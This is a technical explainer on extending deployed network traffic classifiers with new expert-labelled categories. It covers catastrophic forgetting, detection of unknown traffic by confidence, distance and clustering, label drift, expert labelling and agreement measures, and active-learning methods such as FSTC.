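# Adding expert-labelled categories to a deployed network traffic classifier: catastrophic forgetting and label drift

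## What is a traffic classifier, and why must its list of categories grow?

A network traffic classifier is software that sorts the traffic crossing a network into categories, such as the application that produced it, the kind of service, or a type of attack. Encryption now hides the content of most traffic, so the classifier has to rely on visible features such as the size and timing of packets. Most recent classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and this training fixes the list of categories they can output. New applications and attacks keep appearing after training, so the operator has to extend the list while the classifier is in service.

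Operators use a classifier's labels to make firewall decisions, prioritise certain services and enforce usage policies (Luxemburk and Čejka, 2022, *Fine-grained TLS services classification with reject option*), and also to detect intrusions and bill by service (Qin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *PRIME*). In mobile networks, the labels can also guide how a base station divides its transmit power. *SEROA* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models a base station that does this according to what each service needs, which is 5 megabits per second for high-rate media and 50 kilobits per second for interactive low-rate services. The classifier labels each connection only once, from its first packets, so confusing these two services makes the assumed need wrong by a factor of 100 until the connection ends.

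### Flows, and what encryption leaves visible

A traffic classifier labels flows. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some interval and share certain properties. These properties are traditionally the "5-tuple": source and destination address, source and destination port, and transport protocol. A 5-tuple identifies only one direction of a conversation, so traffic classifiers usually join the two directions to put a request and its reply in the same flow.

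Most flows are short. Luxemburk and Čejka recorded 140 million flows on the Czech national research network in October 2021, and the median flow had 13 packets. Almost 60% lasted less than a second.

Encryption hides the contents of packets, but anyone on the path can still measure each packet's size, its direction and the time since the previous packet. Some header fields also stay readable. For example, *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels* (2026) uses the TCP window size (how much data the receiver will accept), the time-to-live counter and the TCP flags, along with packet length, direction and timing.

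Part of the handshake that opens an encrypted connection also travels unencrypted, and a classifier can depend heavily on it. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, tested this on traffic protected by TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. Their model saw the first five recorded packets of each flow and identified the right application 90.35% of the time. Shuffling the payload bytes of every packet but the first lowered accuracy only to 89.04%, so the encrypted bytes contributed almost nothing. Shuffling only the first packet's payload, which can hold the readable part of the server's handshake, lowered it to 61.14%.

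The same experiments show that published scores can be misleading. Leaving addresses and ports in the input raised the score of ET-BERT, a well-known model, from 60% to 85%, because many 5-tuples in the data each belonged to a single application. A model can memorise those pairings instead of learning how the application behaves, and would probably lose the advantage once the servers changed.

The server name, one of the readable handshake fields, can also supply training labels, as it did for Luxemburk and Čejka. This source may become unavailable, because Rescorla, Oku and colleagues' *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a standard published in March 2026, describes how to encrypt the opening message that carries the name.

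### Backbone, head and softmax

A neural classifier has two parts. The backbone turns a flow into a feature vector, a list of numbers that should be similar for flows of the same category. The head turns that vector into one score per category. *A First Look at Class Incremental Learning* (Bovenzi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses a small classifier of this kind to recognise 40 Android apps. The classifier's input is the size, direction and timing of 100 packets. Two convolutional layers, which pick up short patterns along the sequence, and one further layer reduce this to 256 numbers. For each app, the head multiplies those numbers by that app's own set of weights and adds up the results to get a score. Adding a forty-first app to the head only requires one more set of weights, but it is difficult to train them without spoiling the rest of the classifier.

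A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If z_k is the score of category k, and there are K categories, then

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

and the classifier outputs the category with the largest p_k. The probabilities always add up to one, and every category in the sum is one that the model already has. There is no term for "something else".

Suppose three categories receive scores of 5, 1 and 1. Softmax gives the first a probability of 96%. If an unfamiliar flow matches nothing well and receives −5, −9 and −9, the first category still gets 96%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The classifier can therefore confidently label a flow from an application released yesterday as a video call. Yang, Finamore and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning and Zero-Day Traffic Classification*, trace part of this overconfidence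 to normalising over known applications alone. Luxemburk and Čejka conclude that it makes little sense to force a decision on such flows, and they allow their classifier to label them "unknown".

### Why the first list is never enough

A traffic classifier's list of categories must grow partly because network traffic changes. Luxemburk and Čejka write that new apps and services appear every week, and Qin and colleagues note that an intrusion detector trained on older attacks may miss new variants.

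The other reason the list must grow is that it was incomplete when the classifier was deployed. Yang and colleagues examined four weeks of traffic from four commercial deployments in China, where a payload-inspection engine had assigned 3,231 different application labels. A classifier with the 50 most common applications, a long list by academic standards, would cover 68% of flows, and one with the top 200 would cover 94%. The next 635 applications account for about 5% of flows and average around 750 examples each, compared with 50,000 for the top 200. Many of the categories an operator might want to add later are therefore rare and have little training data. The same is true in intrusion detection, so *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels* uses the rarest attacks as the new categories in its experiment, with five to ten labelled flows for each.

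### The update cycle

*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) describes the general process for image recognition. A system should mark unfamiliar inputs as unknown, people should label them, and the system should then add the new categories to its classifier. The operator of a deployed traffic classifier also tests the updated model on old and new categories, and releases it if it passes. The cycle repeats when another unfamiliar application appears. Each step depends on the one before, so if the detector mistakes a new attack for ordinary browsing, no expert sees it and no update can add it.

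A classifier can be updated by full retraining or incrementally. Full retraining trains a fresh model on all the data for old and new categories together, which produces the joint model. An incremental update continues training the existing model on new data, which can include examples of old categories as well as new ones. *Incremental Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks* (2026) compares a policy that trains on each new attack family by itself with one that also gathers fresh examples of the families already seen.

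Incremental updates are attractive because they save time. Bovenzi and colleagues needed 23.04 minutes to train their 40-app model from scratch, and 2.23 minutes to add two apps to a model that had 38. Most operators can spare 23 minutes, so at that scale time alone is a weak argument against full retraining. The argument gets stronger with larger models and frequent updates. Full retraining also requires the old data, which may not have been kept. Luxemburk and Čejka could not store all the traffic that passed their probes, and kept only one flow in fifteen from the busiest services.

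### Class-incremental learning

Class-incremental learning means adding categories in steps to one classifier, which must then choose among all of them. Research on "continual" or "incremental" learning also covers easier problems, and results for those do not carry over to class-incremental learning.

*Three types of incremental learning* (Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three cases. In task-incremental learning, the model is told which batch of categories to choose from. A traffic classifier would be told, for example, that a flow belongs to one of the apps added in March, and would only have to pick which one. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same and only the inputs change, as when a classifier for the same ten apps moves from home connections to a university campus. In class-incremental learning, the model must choose among all the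 categories, old and new, without being told the batch.

Van de Ven and colleagues measured the difference on images of handwritten digits. They split the ten digits into five batches of two and trained a network on one batch after another, with no protection against forgetting. When the network was given the batch an image came from, it was right 84% of the time. When it only had to sort digits into two groups, which were the same in every batch, it scored 60%. When it had to identify the digit out of all ten, it scored 20%, which is what a model would get by classifying the two digits in the last batch perfectly and getting the other eight wrong every time. Training on all the digits at once gave at least 98% in all three settings.

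An experiment that tells the classifier which batch a test example's category came from can therefore make an update method look far better than it would be in service. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) note in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* that, in the extreme case where an update adds a single category, naming the update reveals the correct category.

### Measuring an update

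Accuracy is the share of flows that receive the right label. Macro-F1 takes more steps. For each category, precision is the share of flows given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of the category's own flows that receive it. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all categories, so a category with a hundred flows counts as much as one with a million.

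Two further measures, both from Chaudhry and colleagues, describe what an update did. Write a(k, j) for the accuracy on category j after update k. Forgetting on an old category is its best accuracy after any earlier update minus its accuracy now:

forgetting on j = max over earlier updates l of a(l, j) − a(k, j)

The overall figure is the average of this over the old categories. Intransigence measures how far the updated model falls short in learning the newest category. It is the joint model's accuracy on that category minus the updated model's.

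An invented example shows how the measures behave. Three updates each add one category to a deployed classifier: first a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), then video calls, then a game. The table leaves out the classifier's original categories to keep the sums short.

| Category | Test flows | After update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 100 | 90% | 92% | 40% | 91% |
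| Video calls | 4,900 | – | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Game | 5,000 | – | – | 97% | 98% |

Forgetting is 92 − 40 = 52 points on the botnet and 96 − 95 = 1 point on video calls, for an average of 26.5. The botnet's starting point is 92, not its first score of 90, because the second update happened to raise it to 92 before the third lowered it to 40. Intransigence is 98 − 97 = 1 point, as the third update taught the classifier to recognise the game almost perfectly.

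This loss barely shows in overall accuracy, which was 95.9% on the two categories present after the second update and is 95.5% on all three after the third. The 52 botnet flows that the model no longer catches are only half a percent of the 10,000 test flows. Macro-F1 is much more sensitive to the loss. If there are no false botnet alarms, precision is 100% throughout and the botnet's F1 falls from 96% to 57%, which alone lowers a three-category average by 13 points. In real traffic with 200 applications, Yang and colleagues likewise found that the share of correctly labelled flows stayed satisfactory while accuracy on the less popular applications fell.

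Evaluations need to report forgetting and intransigence together, because it is easy to bring either one to zero alone. A model that nobody updates, for example, has zero forgetting but learns no new categories. Some of the decline on old categories after an update may also come from the longer list, which makes classification harder even for a model trained on all the data. Yang and colleagues found that going from 50 to 200 applications lowered accuracy on the ten most popular. The joint model helps to separate this effect from forgetting. In the table, it reaches 91% on the botnet, so the longer list could explain about one of the 52 lost points.

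### Three causes of decline

A deployed classifier's scores can fall because of catastrophic forgetting, traffic drift or label drift. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of accuracy on old categories that occurs when training on new ones changes weights needed to recognise the old ones. Traffic drift is a change over time in how an existing category's traffic looks, as when a new version of an app changes the sizes of the packets it sends. Label drift is a change over time in the label that the same traffic would receive, for example after an operator splits one category into two. A fixed set of old flows with fixed labels helps to distinguish forgetting from drift. If the score on that set drops straight after an update, neither form of drift can be the cause.

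## How does a deployed classifier find traffic of a category it was never taught?

A classifier with a fixed list of categories assigns every flow to one of them, so the operator needs a separate test to find flows that belong to none. Most tests compute a score for each flow, such as the classifier's confidence or the flow's distance from known traffic, and flag the flow as unknown if the score crosses a threshold. Some systems then group similar flagged flows, because an expert can label a group much faster than each flow separately.

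### Thresholds on confidence

The simplest test compares the classifier's highest softmax probability for a flow with a chosen threshold. If the probability reaches the threshold, the flow keeps the classifier's label. Otherwise it counts as unknown. This works with any softmax classifier and needs no further training.

A network can be confident about traffic unlike anything in its training data, partly because it extrapolates. The head's weights are fixed, so features twice as large produce scores twice as far apart. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the first category a probability of 67%. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises it to 87%, and multiplying the original scores by five raises it to more than 99%. An unfamiliar flow with unusually large features can therefore get a higher confidence than a typical known flow.

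Another cause is overlap. The backbone learns features that separate the known categories, and it may give an unfamiliar flow almost the same feature vector as a known one. No threshold on the head's output can then separate the two. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), which deals with medical text, cites a 2021 analysis in which Pearce and colleagues consider overlap more important than extrapolation. The paper also describes saturation, in which the top probability is exactly 1 for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so a threshold cannot separate them.

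Saleem, Islam and Islam (2026), in *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation*, found severe overlap in traffic from anonymity networks. For each network, they trained classifiers on all but one service, then tested them with the missing service included. On the network FreeNet, a classifier trained without video labelled 88% of video flows as browsing, with a mean confidence of 98%. These classifiers were collections of decision trees, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

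A confidence threshold helped most where confidence on the services left out of training was lowest. On the Tor network, where that confidence averaged 68%, rejecting flows below the threshold raised one classifier's macro-F1 from 56.4% to 64.9%. The gain was about 3 points on FreeNet and on ZeroNet, a similar network. On I2P, the same classifier scored 46.1% with or without rejection, compared with 88.8% when it was trained on every service.

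Thresholds do better when the new traffic is distinctive. In *FG-SAT*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2024) left email out of their classifier's training data but included it in the test. With a threshold of 0.975, 70% of the email traffic fell below it and over 85% of the known traffic fell above it. They concluded that a suitable threshold can identify unknown traffic effectively, but these rates would help an expert very little on a network where unknown traffic is rare.

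### Why most flagged flows can be old

Suppose a network carries a million flows a day and 1% of them are unknown. If the classifier flags 70% of the 10,000 unknown flows, it puts 7,000 in the queue for expert review. If 15% of the 990,000 known flows also fall below the threshold, they add 148,500 to the queue. Only 4.5% of the queue is then unknown traffic, so an expert would have to examine about 22 flows to find an unknown one.

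In general, if u is the unknown share of traffic, d the share of unknown flows that the detector flags, and f the share of known flows that it flags by mistake, then

new share of the queue = u × d / [u × d + (1 − u) × f]

For half the queue to be new in this example, f would have to fall from 15% to 0.7% while d stayed the same. Lowering the confidence threshold reduces f, but the classifier then misses more unknown traffic.

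The formula also implies that the share of the queue that is new falls as the classifier's list of categories covers more of the traffic. In the commercial deployments that Yang and colleagues examined, a list of the top 50 applications would leave 32% of flows unknown, and with the same detection rates 69% of the queue would be new. A list of the top 200 would leave only 6% unknown, and 23% of the queue would be new. A single new attack could make up far less than 6% of flows.

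The share of unknown traffic a detector finds is therefore not very informative unless its false alarms are also reported. In one condition of *Jev-IDS* (2026), a comparison of intrusion detectors, a random forest caught every new type of attack, but its precision over the whole test was only 59.8%.

### Measuring distance instead of confidence

A detector can also measure how far a flow's feature vector lies from a prototype, a point that represents a known category. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, compared this distance test with a softmax threshold on the same feature vectors, setting both to accept the same share of known flows. The softmax test wrongly accepted 61% of unknown flows as known, and the distance test 34%.

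Sharma and colleagues found that their distance test detected new categories better when they did not train the backbone to pull flows of one category together and push different categories apart. The more widely the feature vectors separated the known categories, the worse the detector did, with a correlation of −0.88. A plausible explanation is that the backbone discards details that do not help to separate known applications, even if they would distinguish a new one.

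*UDFS* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It trains tight clusters around the known categories and sets a separate threshold for each. It had the highest F1 in its open-world tests, where the competing models scored close to zero on one dataset. However, those tests compared whole systems, so the tight clusters may not explain the result. Sharma and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they removed the training goals and kept the rest of the system, though only with one model.

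### Sorting unknown traffic into groups

An expert cannot examine 155,500 flows a day but could examine a dozen groups of them. *Autonomous Unknown-Application Filtering and Labeling for DL-based Traffic Classifier Update* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system that forms such groups automatically, though it classifies individual packets instead of flows.

The system first flags packets whose confidence scores fall below a threshold, which it sets from the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier is right 97% of the time, the threshold is the score that 3% of known packets fall below. Most known packets scored close to 1, while the scores of unknown packets varied widely. The threshold therefore catches some unknown packets but misses those with high scores.

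To recover a new application's high-confidence packets, which the cut missed, the system trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the packets below the cut from the classifier's old training data. It then applies the discriminator to the packets above the cut and flags those that look new.

This step works only if most packets below the cut really are new. In the experiments, unknown packets made up at least half of the simulated traffic, so known packets contributed few wrong examples. In the earlier case of a million flows, only 10,000 are unknown, while 3% of the known flows, or 29,700, would fall below the cut. At least about three-quarters of the discriminator's examples of "new" traffic would then be known traffic.

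The system next takes the flagged packets' feature vectors from inside the classifier and shortens them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most and describes each packet by its position along them. In the main experiments, seven numbers per packet preserved 95% of the original content.

K-means clustering then sorts the packets into k groups. It picks k packets at random as the first centres and assigns every packet to its nearest centre. It moves each centre to the mean of its packets and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving.

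Nobody knows in advance how many new applications there are, so the system tries every k from one up to a limit and calculates the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) for each:

BIC = V × ln(R / V) + k × ln(V)

Here V is the number of packets and R is the sum of their distances from their cluster centres. Adding clusters reduces R, which lowers the first term, but the second term adds a penalty for each cluster. The system chooses the k at which BIC drops most from its value at k − 1. The more usual rule, choosing the k with the lowest BIC, could produce far too many clusters. With 9,000 packets, an extra cluster raises the penalty by only 9.1, which a reduction in R of about 0.1% offsets.

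Zhang and colleagues ran three tests, each with nine known applications and two or three new ones. Of the pairs of packets in the same cluster, 72% to 83% came from the same application, so the clusters were quite mixed. Of the pairs from the same application, 83% to 94% shared a cluster. The system then added the clusters to the old training data and updated the classifier. The network they judged best overall had an average F1 of 97.1% to 97.4% on the old applications alone before the update, and 96.0% to 97.1% after it. Google Maps, one of the new applications, did worse than the others because its packets resembled those of another new application.

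The clusters have no names, so the updated classifier can recognise "new category 1" but cannot identify it as Discord. The operator needs to know which application it is to decide how to treat the traffic. Zhang and colleagues note that the application's identity stays unknown unless the network provider or a user supplies it.

### Newer ways to decide what is new

Recent systems combine several signals. *M3S-UPD* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a classifier trained on a small labelled sample, then clusters unlabelled traffic with DBSCAN, which joins flows in dense regions of the feature space and does not need the number of clusters in advance. The system treats a cluster as potentially unknown if its centre is too far from the centre of every known category.

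The system then compares this result with the classifier's confidence. A flow counts as unknown only if its cluster is far from all known categories and the classifier's confidence in its label is among the lowest in the data. If the confidence is among the highest and the cluster matches the classifier's label, the system adds the flow to the training set under that label. It leaves flows with middling confidence for the next round. The method is self-supervised, meaning the system produces its own labels for known traffic. Requiring two signs of novelty should reduce false alarms, but the system would probably miss new traffic like the FreeNet video, which its classifier labelled as browsing with very high confidence.

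Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation-Enhanced Clustering Acceleration for Encrypted Traffic Classification*, describe NetClus, which uses clusters mainly to speed up classification. It also looks for tight clusters that match no known category, using two measures. The first, called strength, compares the average distance a between flows in the same cluster with the average distance b to flows in the nearest other cluster:

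strength = |b − a| / max(a, b)

If a is 1 and b is 5, strength is 0.8. The second measure, ratio, is the share of nearby flows that carry the same provisional label. A known category should have a high ratio and high strength. A cluster with a low ratio and high strength is probably new, because its flows resemble one another but do not fit the surrounding labels. Traffic from a known category that is hard to classify is less likely to form a tight cluster, which helps to separate it from new traffic.

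Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *TAO-Net*, try to name the new traffic as well as find it. The first of their system's two stages calculates

S = 0.6 × r + 0.4 × c

and flags traffic as unknown if S is above 0.75. To obtain r, the system finds the main directions in which known traffic varies and measures how much of the new feature vector lies outside them. The other term, c, is the total change in the network's internal representation from one layer to the next, which tends to be smaller for known traffic.

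In the second stage, an ordinary classifier labels the known traffic, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, names the rest. Its prompt lists candidate applications and asks for exactly one. The shortest list gave the best results. On a dataset of Chinese applications, listing every application in the dataset lowered macro-F1 from 96.8% to 92.6%. Someone must therefore know which new applications to expect, because GPT-4o would give an unforeseen one a wrong name from the list.

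The table shows how these systems did. TAO-Net's accuracy is its reported micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every item gets one label.

| System | Dataset | Known / new categories | Unknown share of data | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3S-UPD (Yuan and colleagues) | ISCXTor (Tor traffic) | 3 / 5 | 43% | 94.7% | 2.0% |
| M3S-UPD | ISCXTor | 5 / 3 | 29% | 84.6% | 2.9% |
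| M3S-UPD | TDTor (Tor traffic) | 3 / 4 | 45% | 94.3% | 2.2% |
| M3S-UPD | TDTor | 5 / 2 | 14% | 91.5% | 1.7% |
| TAO-Net (Wang and colleagues) | CHNAPP (Chinese apps) | 4 / 2 | 30% | 96.6% | Not given |
| TAO-Net | ISCXVPN (VPN traffic) | 9 / 4 | 30% | 94.9% | Not given |
| TAO-Net | ISCXTor | 8 / 4 | 30% | 96.0% | Not given |
| NetClus (Huang and colleagues) | USTC-TFC (malware and ordinary apps) | 9 / 1 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

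The accuracy figures for M3S-UPD and TAO-Net measure different tasks, because in these tests M3S-UPD only had to label new traffic "unknown", while TAO-Net had to choose the right application. TAO-Net's overall error of 3% to 5% includes both detection and naming mistakes, so it does not show how many known flows the first stage flagged as new. The evidence for NetClus is a plot in which one held-out malware family, Tinba, appears apart from the other traffic.

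Unknown traffic was also far more common in these datasets than in the million-flow example. If 2% of the known flows in that example raised false alarms, they would add 19,800 flows to the queue, and at most about a third of the queue would be unknown traffic, which is still much better than 4.5%. But M3S-UPD's accuracy on ISCXTor fell as the number of known categories grew, from 96.0% with one to 83.3% with seven, so its results with three or five categories may not hold for a classifier with 200.

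Differences between recordings can also make new traffic too easy to find. Sharma and colleagues examined a dataset in which each recording contained a single application. Using only which recording each flow came from, a decision tree identified the application with a macro-F1 of 0.983. A detector tested on such data might learn to recognise an unfamiliar recording instead of an unfamiliar application. The risk is greatest when known and new traffic come from different datasets, as in the tests of *MalRAG* (2025), a malicious-traffic detector based on a language model. It also affects the first test by Zhang and colleagues, in which all the known applications came from a public dataset and both new ones came from their own recordings. Their second test is more convincing because both new applications and most of the known ones came from the public dataset. The updated classifier did about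 equally well in both tests.

### Changed, merged and split categories

A detector that reliably finds unusual traffic can still flag an old category as new. Suppose a new version of a video application sends packets of different sizes. Its flows resemble one another but lie far from the old ones, and the classifier may have little confidence in them, so they could pass every test described above. If the expert recognises the application, the mistake wastes only some of their time. If not, the application gets a second category, the update trains the classifier to separate two versions of the same application, and any firewall rule for the old label stops covering the new version.

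Fairly ordinary changes can make known traffic look unfamiliar. Cui and colleagues found that changes in the application, the content or the video resolution altered packet headers substantially. They kept only the 25 of 39 header fields that varied less within a category under such changes than between categories, which raised accuracy under changed conditions from 84.1% to 89.8%. Stable features should also reduce false discoveries, though the experiment did not measure this. A change of server may also be enough. In traffic from a national research network, Sharma and colleagues found that macro-F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.59 when the test flows went to servers absent from the training data.

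A simple check is whether an old category shrank when the new cluster appeared. If video calls fall by 5,000 flows a day just as a cluster of 5,000 appears, a software update is a more likely explanation than a new application.

The other serious error is to merge two new categories. When Yuan and colleagues started with three known types of Tor traffic and let an expert label what the system found, the updated classifier often mistook chat for email and audio for browsing, none of which were among the original three types. The confusion between chat and email almost disappeared when chat was one of the types known from the start.

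Merging is especially dangerous if an expert inspects only a sample of each cluster. Suppose 95% of a cluster comes from a new game and 5% from a new botnet. A random sample of ten flows has a 60% chance of containing no botnet traffic. In that case, the expert would label the whole cluster as the game, and the next update would teach the classifier to treat the botnet as harmless.

Splitting one category into several clusters is easier to correct than merging several categories into one. In *LLM-based Continuous Intrusion Detection Framework for Next-Gen Networks*, Adjewa, Esseghir and Merghem-Boulahia (2024) clustered traffic from two new types of attack and got four clusters. Their system added an output to the classifier for each cluster, so the two attacks became four categories. An expert could have prevented this by giving the same name to clusters from the same attack. Too many clusters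 are therefore safer than too few when the right number is uncertain.

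## How do experts label the new traffic, and how many labels are needed?

An expert who receives a group of unfamiliar flows has to find out what produced them, decide whether they need their own category, and label enough examples to train the classifier. The expert can rarely tell what produced an encrypted flow from the flow itself, so they have to look for evidence elsewhere. In one experiment, 30 expert labels were enough to add a category, but the dataset was small and nearly half of it was new traffic.

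### What an expert can go on

The quickest clue to a flow's label is the server name, if the handshake still shows it. The name identifies the server, which may not belong to the application or website the user opened. Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK*, recorded visits to 61 websites and used browser logs to trace 36,143 flows to the visits that caused them. Only 13.6% of these flows had a server name that matched the website. Nearly all the others had a readable name from a different domain, because web pages load scripts, images and content from statistics services on many domains.

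A classifier trained on flows labelled by server name therefore learns from only part of a website's traffic. When Huang and Yang trained a model only on flows with matching names, its balanced accuracy (the share of flows it gets right in each category, averaged over categories) was 82% on other flows of that kind and 39% on all flows. Encrypted Client Hello makes server names even less informative, since the visible name may only identify a public entry point. Addresses are also weak evidence, because one hosting company can serve thousands of applications.

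Logs from the device are much better evidence because they can record which application opened each connection. In a public dataset of mobile traffic, Huang and Yang used such logs to identify the application behind 68% of flows, including some with no recoverable server name. But the operator needs access to the device, which a company has for its own laptops but an internet provider does not have for its customers' phones.

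Without logs, an expert who suspects a particular application can run it on a test device, record the traffic and compare it with the unfamiliar flows. Labelling the whole recording with the application's name is risky because the operating system and other programs also send traffic. Huang and Yang measured the effect of such labelling on recordings of 47 Android apps, using logs that gave the true source of each flow. They replaced each flow's label with the most common app among the other flows in its recording. This changed only 4.5% of the labels but removed 23 of the 47 apps from the training labels. Training a simple classifier on the altered labels instead of the original ones raised its accuracy from 25% to 30% but lowered its balanced accuracy from 26% to 15%.

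Even correct labels are of little use for some flows. In the mobile dataset, 321 apps produced flows of six control packets with identical features. Device logs can show which app sent each flow, but a classifier that uses only the packets cannot learn to distinguish these flows by app.

### Why labelling traffic is slow

According to *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024), recruiting large numbers of untrained people to label data, as researchers often do for images, does not work for security data because the labelling would expose confidential information and requires expertise that most people lack. Hiring many security analysts would cost too much.

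Garcia and Valeros (2023), in *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets*, estimate that labelling a dataset takes at least as long as producing it, though they know of no exact calculation. Even a simple attack is awkward to label. Suppose an attacker scans ten closed ports. The scanning tool sends one opening packet to each port, and the operating system may resend it twice. The expert has to decide whether the repeats are part of the attack or normal operating system behaviour.

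*Datasets are not Enough* (Guerra, Catania and Veas, 2021) compares three approaches to labelling. Automatic labelling often uses a controlled network, where the operator launches an attack at a known time and labels the traffic in that period as malicious. In manual labelling, experts examine the traffic themselves, sometimes using charts. Assisted labelling adds a model that suggests labels or chooses which flows the expert sees. The table gives the survey's overall judgements rather than measurements.

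| Approach | Speed | Expertise needed | Accuracy | Resemblance to real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Very fast | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Manual | Slow | High | High | High |
| Assisted | Fast | Medium | Moderate | High |

Guerra and colleagues consider all three hard to reproduce. As a partial remedy, Garcia and Valeros propose writing labelling decisions as rules in a file and publishing it with the data. A rule might label a flow malicious if it comes from a certain address and uses a certain protocol. An operator could keep a similar file privately, so that the next expert can see why a flow got its label. Such records seem to be rare. Of the 36 security datasets that Garcia and Valeros reviewed, only 11 had labels on individual flows. Most of the others had them in file names, folder names or documentation, and four had no usable labels.

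### A new category, a sub-category or a variant

Once the expert knows what produced the flows, they must choose how specific to make the label. Flows from a new version of a known video app get the app's existing label and become new examples of that category. Flows from an unrelated app need a new category. If the known app adds live broadcasts, the choice is less obvious, because the expert could use the existing label or create a sub-category.

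A separate category makes sense if the operator would treat the traffic differently, the classifier can tell it apart, and there are enough examples to train and test on. If the firewall handles live and recorded video the same way, separating them only adds a category and makes classification harder.

The categories on a list should also describe the same aspect of the traffic. Huang and Yang distinguish labels for the application, the website visit, the service that a connection reaches, and the user's activity. A single flow could correctly be labelled "Discord", "voice call" and the name of a cloud provider. If all three are on the list, softmax divides the probability among them, and the classifier outputs only one of the three correct labels.

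Recording more detail than the classifier currently needs is safer, because the operator can train on a broad label now and switch to a finer one later. Garcia and Valeros propose up to seven labels for each flow: whether it is benign, malicious or unknown; whether its source is malicious; whether its destination is malicious; the technique; the sub-technique; the program responsible; and the application protocol. A flow from the port scan could be labelled "malicious", with the technique "discovery", the sub-technique "port discovery" and the program "Nmap".

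As with clusters, detailed labels are easier to merge later than broad ones are to split. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), a paper on personal data in web traffic, notes that people have to repeat manual labelling whenever the list of labels changes.

### Measuring agreement between experts

If two experts label the same flows independently, their disagreements can reveal unclear evidence or badly defined categories. The percentage of matching labels overstates their agreement, because some labels would match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

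κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of flows on which the experts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two experts sort 100 flows into "game" and "botnet". Each expert uses each label 50 times, and they agree on 85 flows. By chance, both would say "game" for 25% of flows and "botnet" for another 25%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 50%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Under the common guidelines given in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026), values above 0.6 are substantial agreement and those above 0.8 are almost perfect.

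Kappa can be low despite high agreement if one label is rare. Suppose each expert labels only five of the 100 flows "botnet", and they agree on 92 flows overall. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. This low value is a useful warning, because the experts agree on just one of the five flows that each labels "botnet". In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which is not about traffic, annotators agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly everything had the same label.

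Experts may agree on categories more easily than on finer judgements. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns web attacks, two experts agreed perfectly (a kappa of 1) when they sorted one dataset into six classes. On another dataset, where experts gave graded scores, pairwise kappa was initially 0.22 to 0.41. It rose to 0.93 to 0.97 after they calibrated their judgements, though partly because they settled disputed cases together. For traffic, it would make sense for two experts to label a small shared sample and clarify the category definitions before they label the rest.

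### Letting the model choose what to label

In active learning, the model selects which flows an expert should label, within a fixed labelling budget. The usual rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the flows the model is least confident about, because a label that confirms a confident and correct prediction adds little information. The expert labels those flows, the system updates the model, and the cycle repeats.

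The flows that the classifier is least confident about may all come from one unusual application, which would leave other new applications without labels. Several systems in the survey by Guerra and colleagues therefore group similar flows first and show the expert some from each group. Another system, from 2017, uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. It accepts a label automatically if more than 95% of the trees agree, and groups the remaining flows into clusters for the expert.

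The survey by Guerra and colleagues does not establish how many labels are enough. They found that the active-learning studies did not track accuracy as labels accumulated, or examine the minimum number in any depth.

### The FSTC algorithm

In 2023, Malekghaini, Tsang and colleagues, in *FSTC*, combined active learning with several ways of adding categories to a trained network. Their algorithm starts with the original classifier, a copy of it, a small labelled sample of old traffic and a budget b. It processes unlabelled traffic in batches and takes these steps for each one:

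1. Run the original classifier on every flow and record its highest softmax probability as its confidence.
2. Do the same with the copy.
3. Select the b flows on which the original is least confident, and the b flows on which the copy is least confident.
4. Combine the two selections and remove duplicates, which leaves at most 2b flows.
5. Ask an expert to label these flows, and add them to those labelled in earlier batches.
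6. If the expert has found a new category, extend the copy's output to include it.
7. Train the copy on all the expert's labels so far, mixed with the sample of old traffic to limit forgetting.

The original never changes, so flows from one new application could keep filling its selection. After an update, the copy recognises that application with more confidence, so the flows it is least confident about are more likely to come from a different new application.

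Malekghaini and colleagues compared several methods for step 6. The simplest replaces the final layer with a larger one. Another freezes the old outputs and adds a new one beside them. A more elaborate method, the neural adapter, freezes the whole original model and trains a second network of the same design beside it, starting with fresh weights. An extra layer, the adapter, helps combine the two networks before a new final layer scores all the categories. The adapter can be an ordinary dense layer or a BLSTM, which reads a sequence in both directions.

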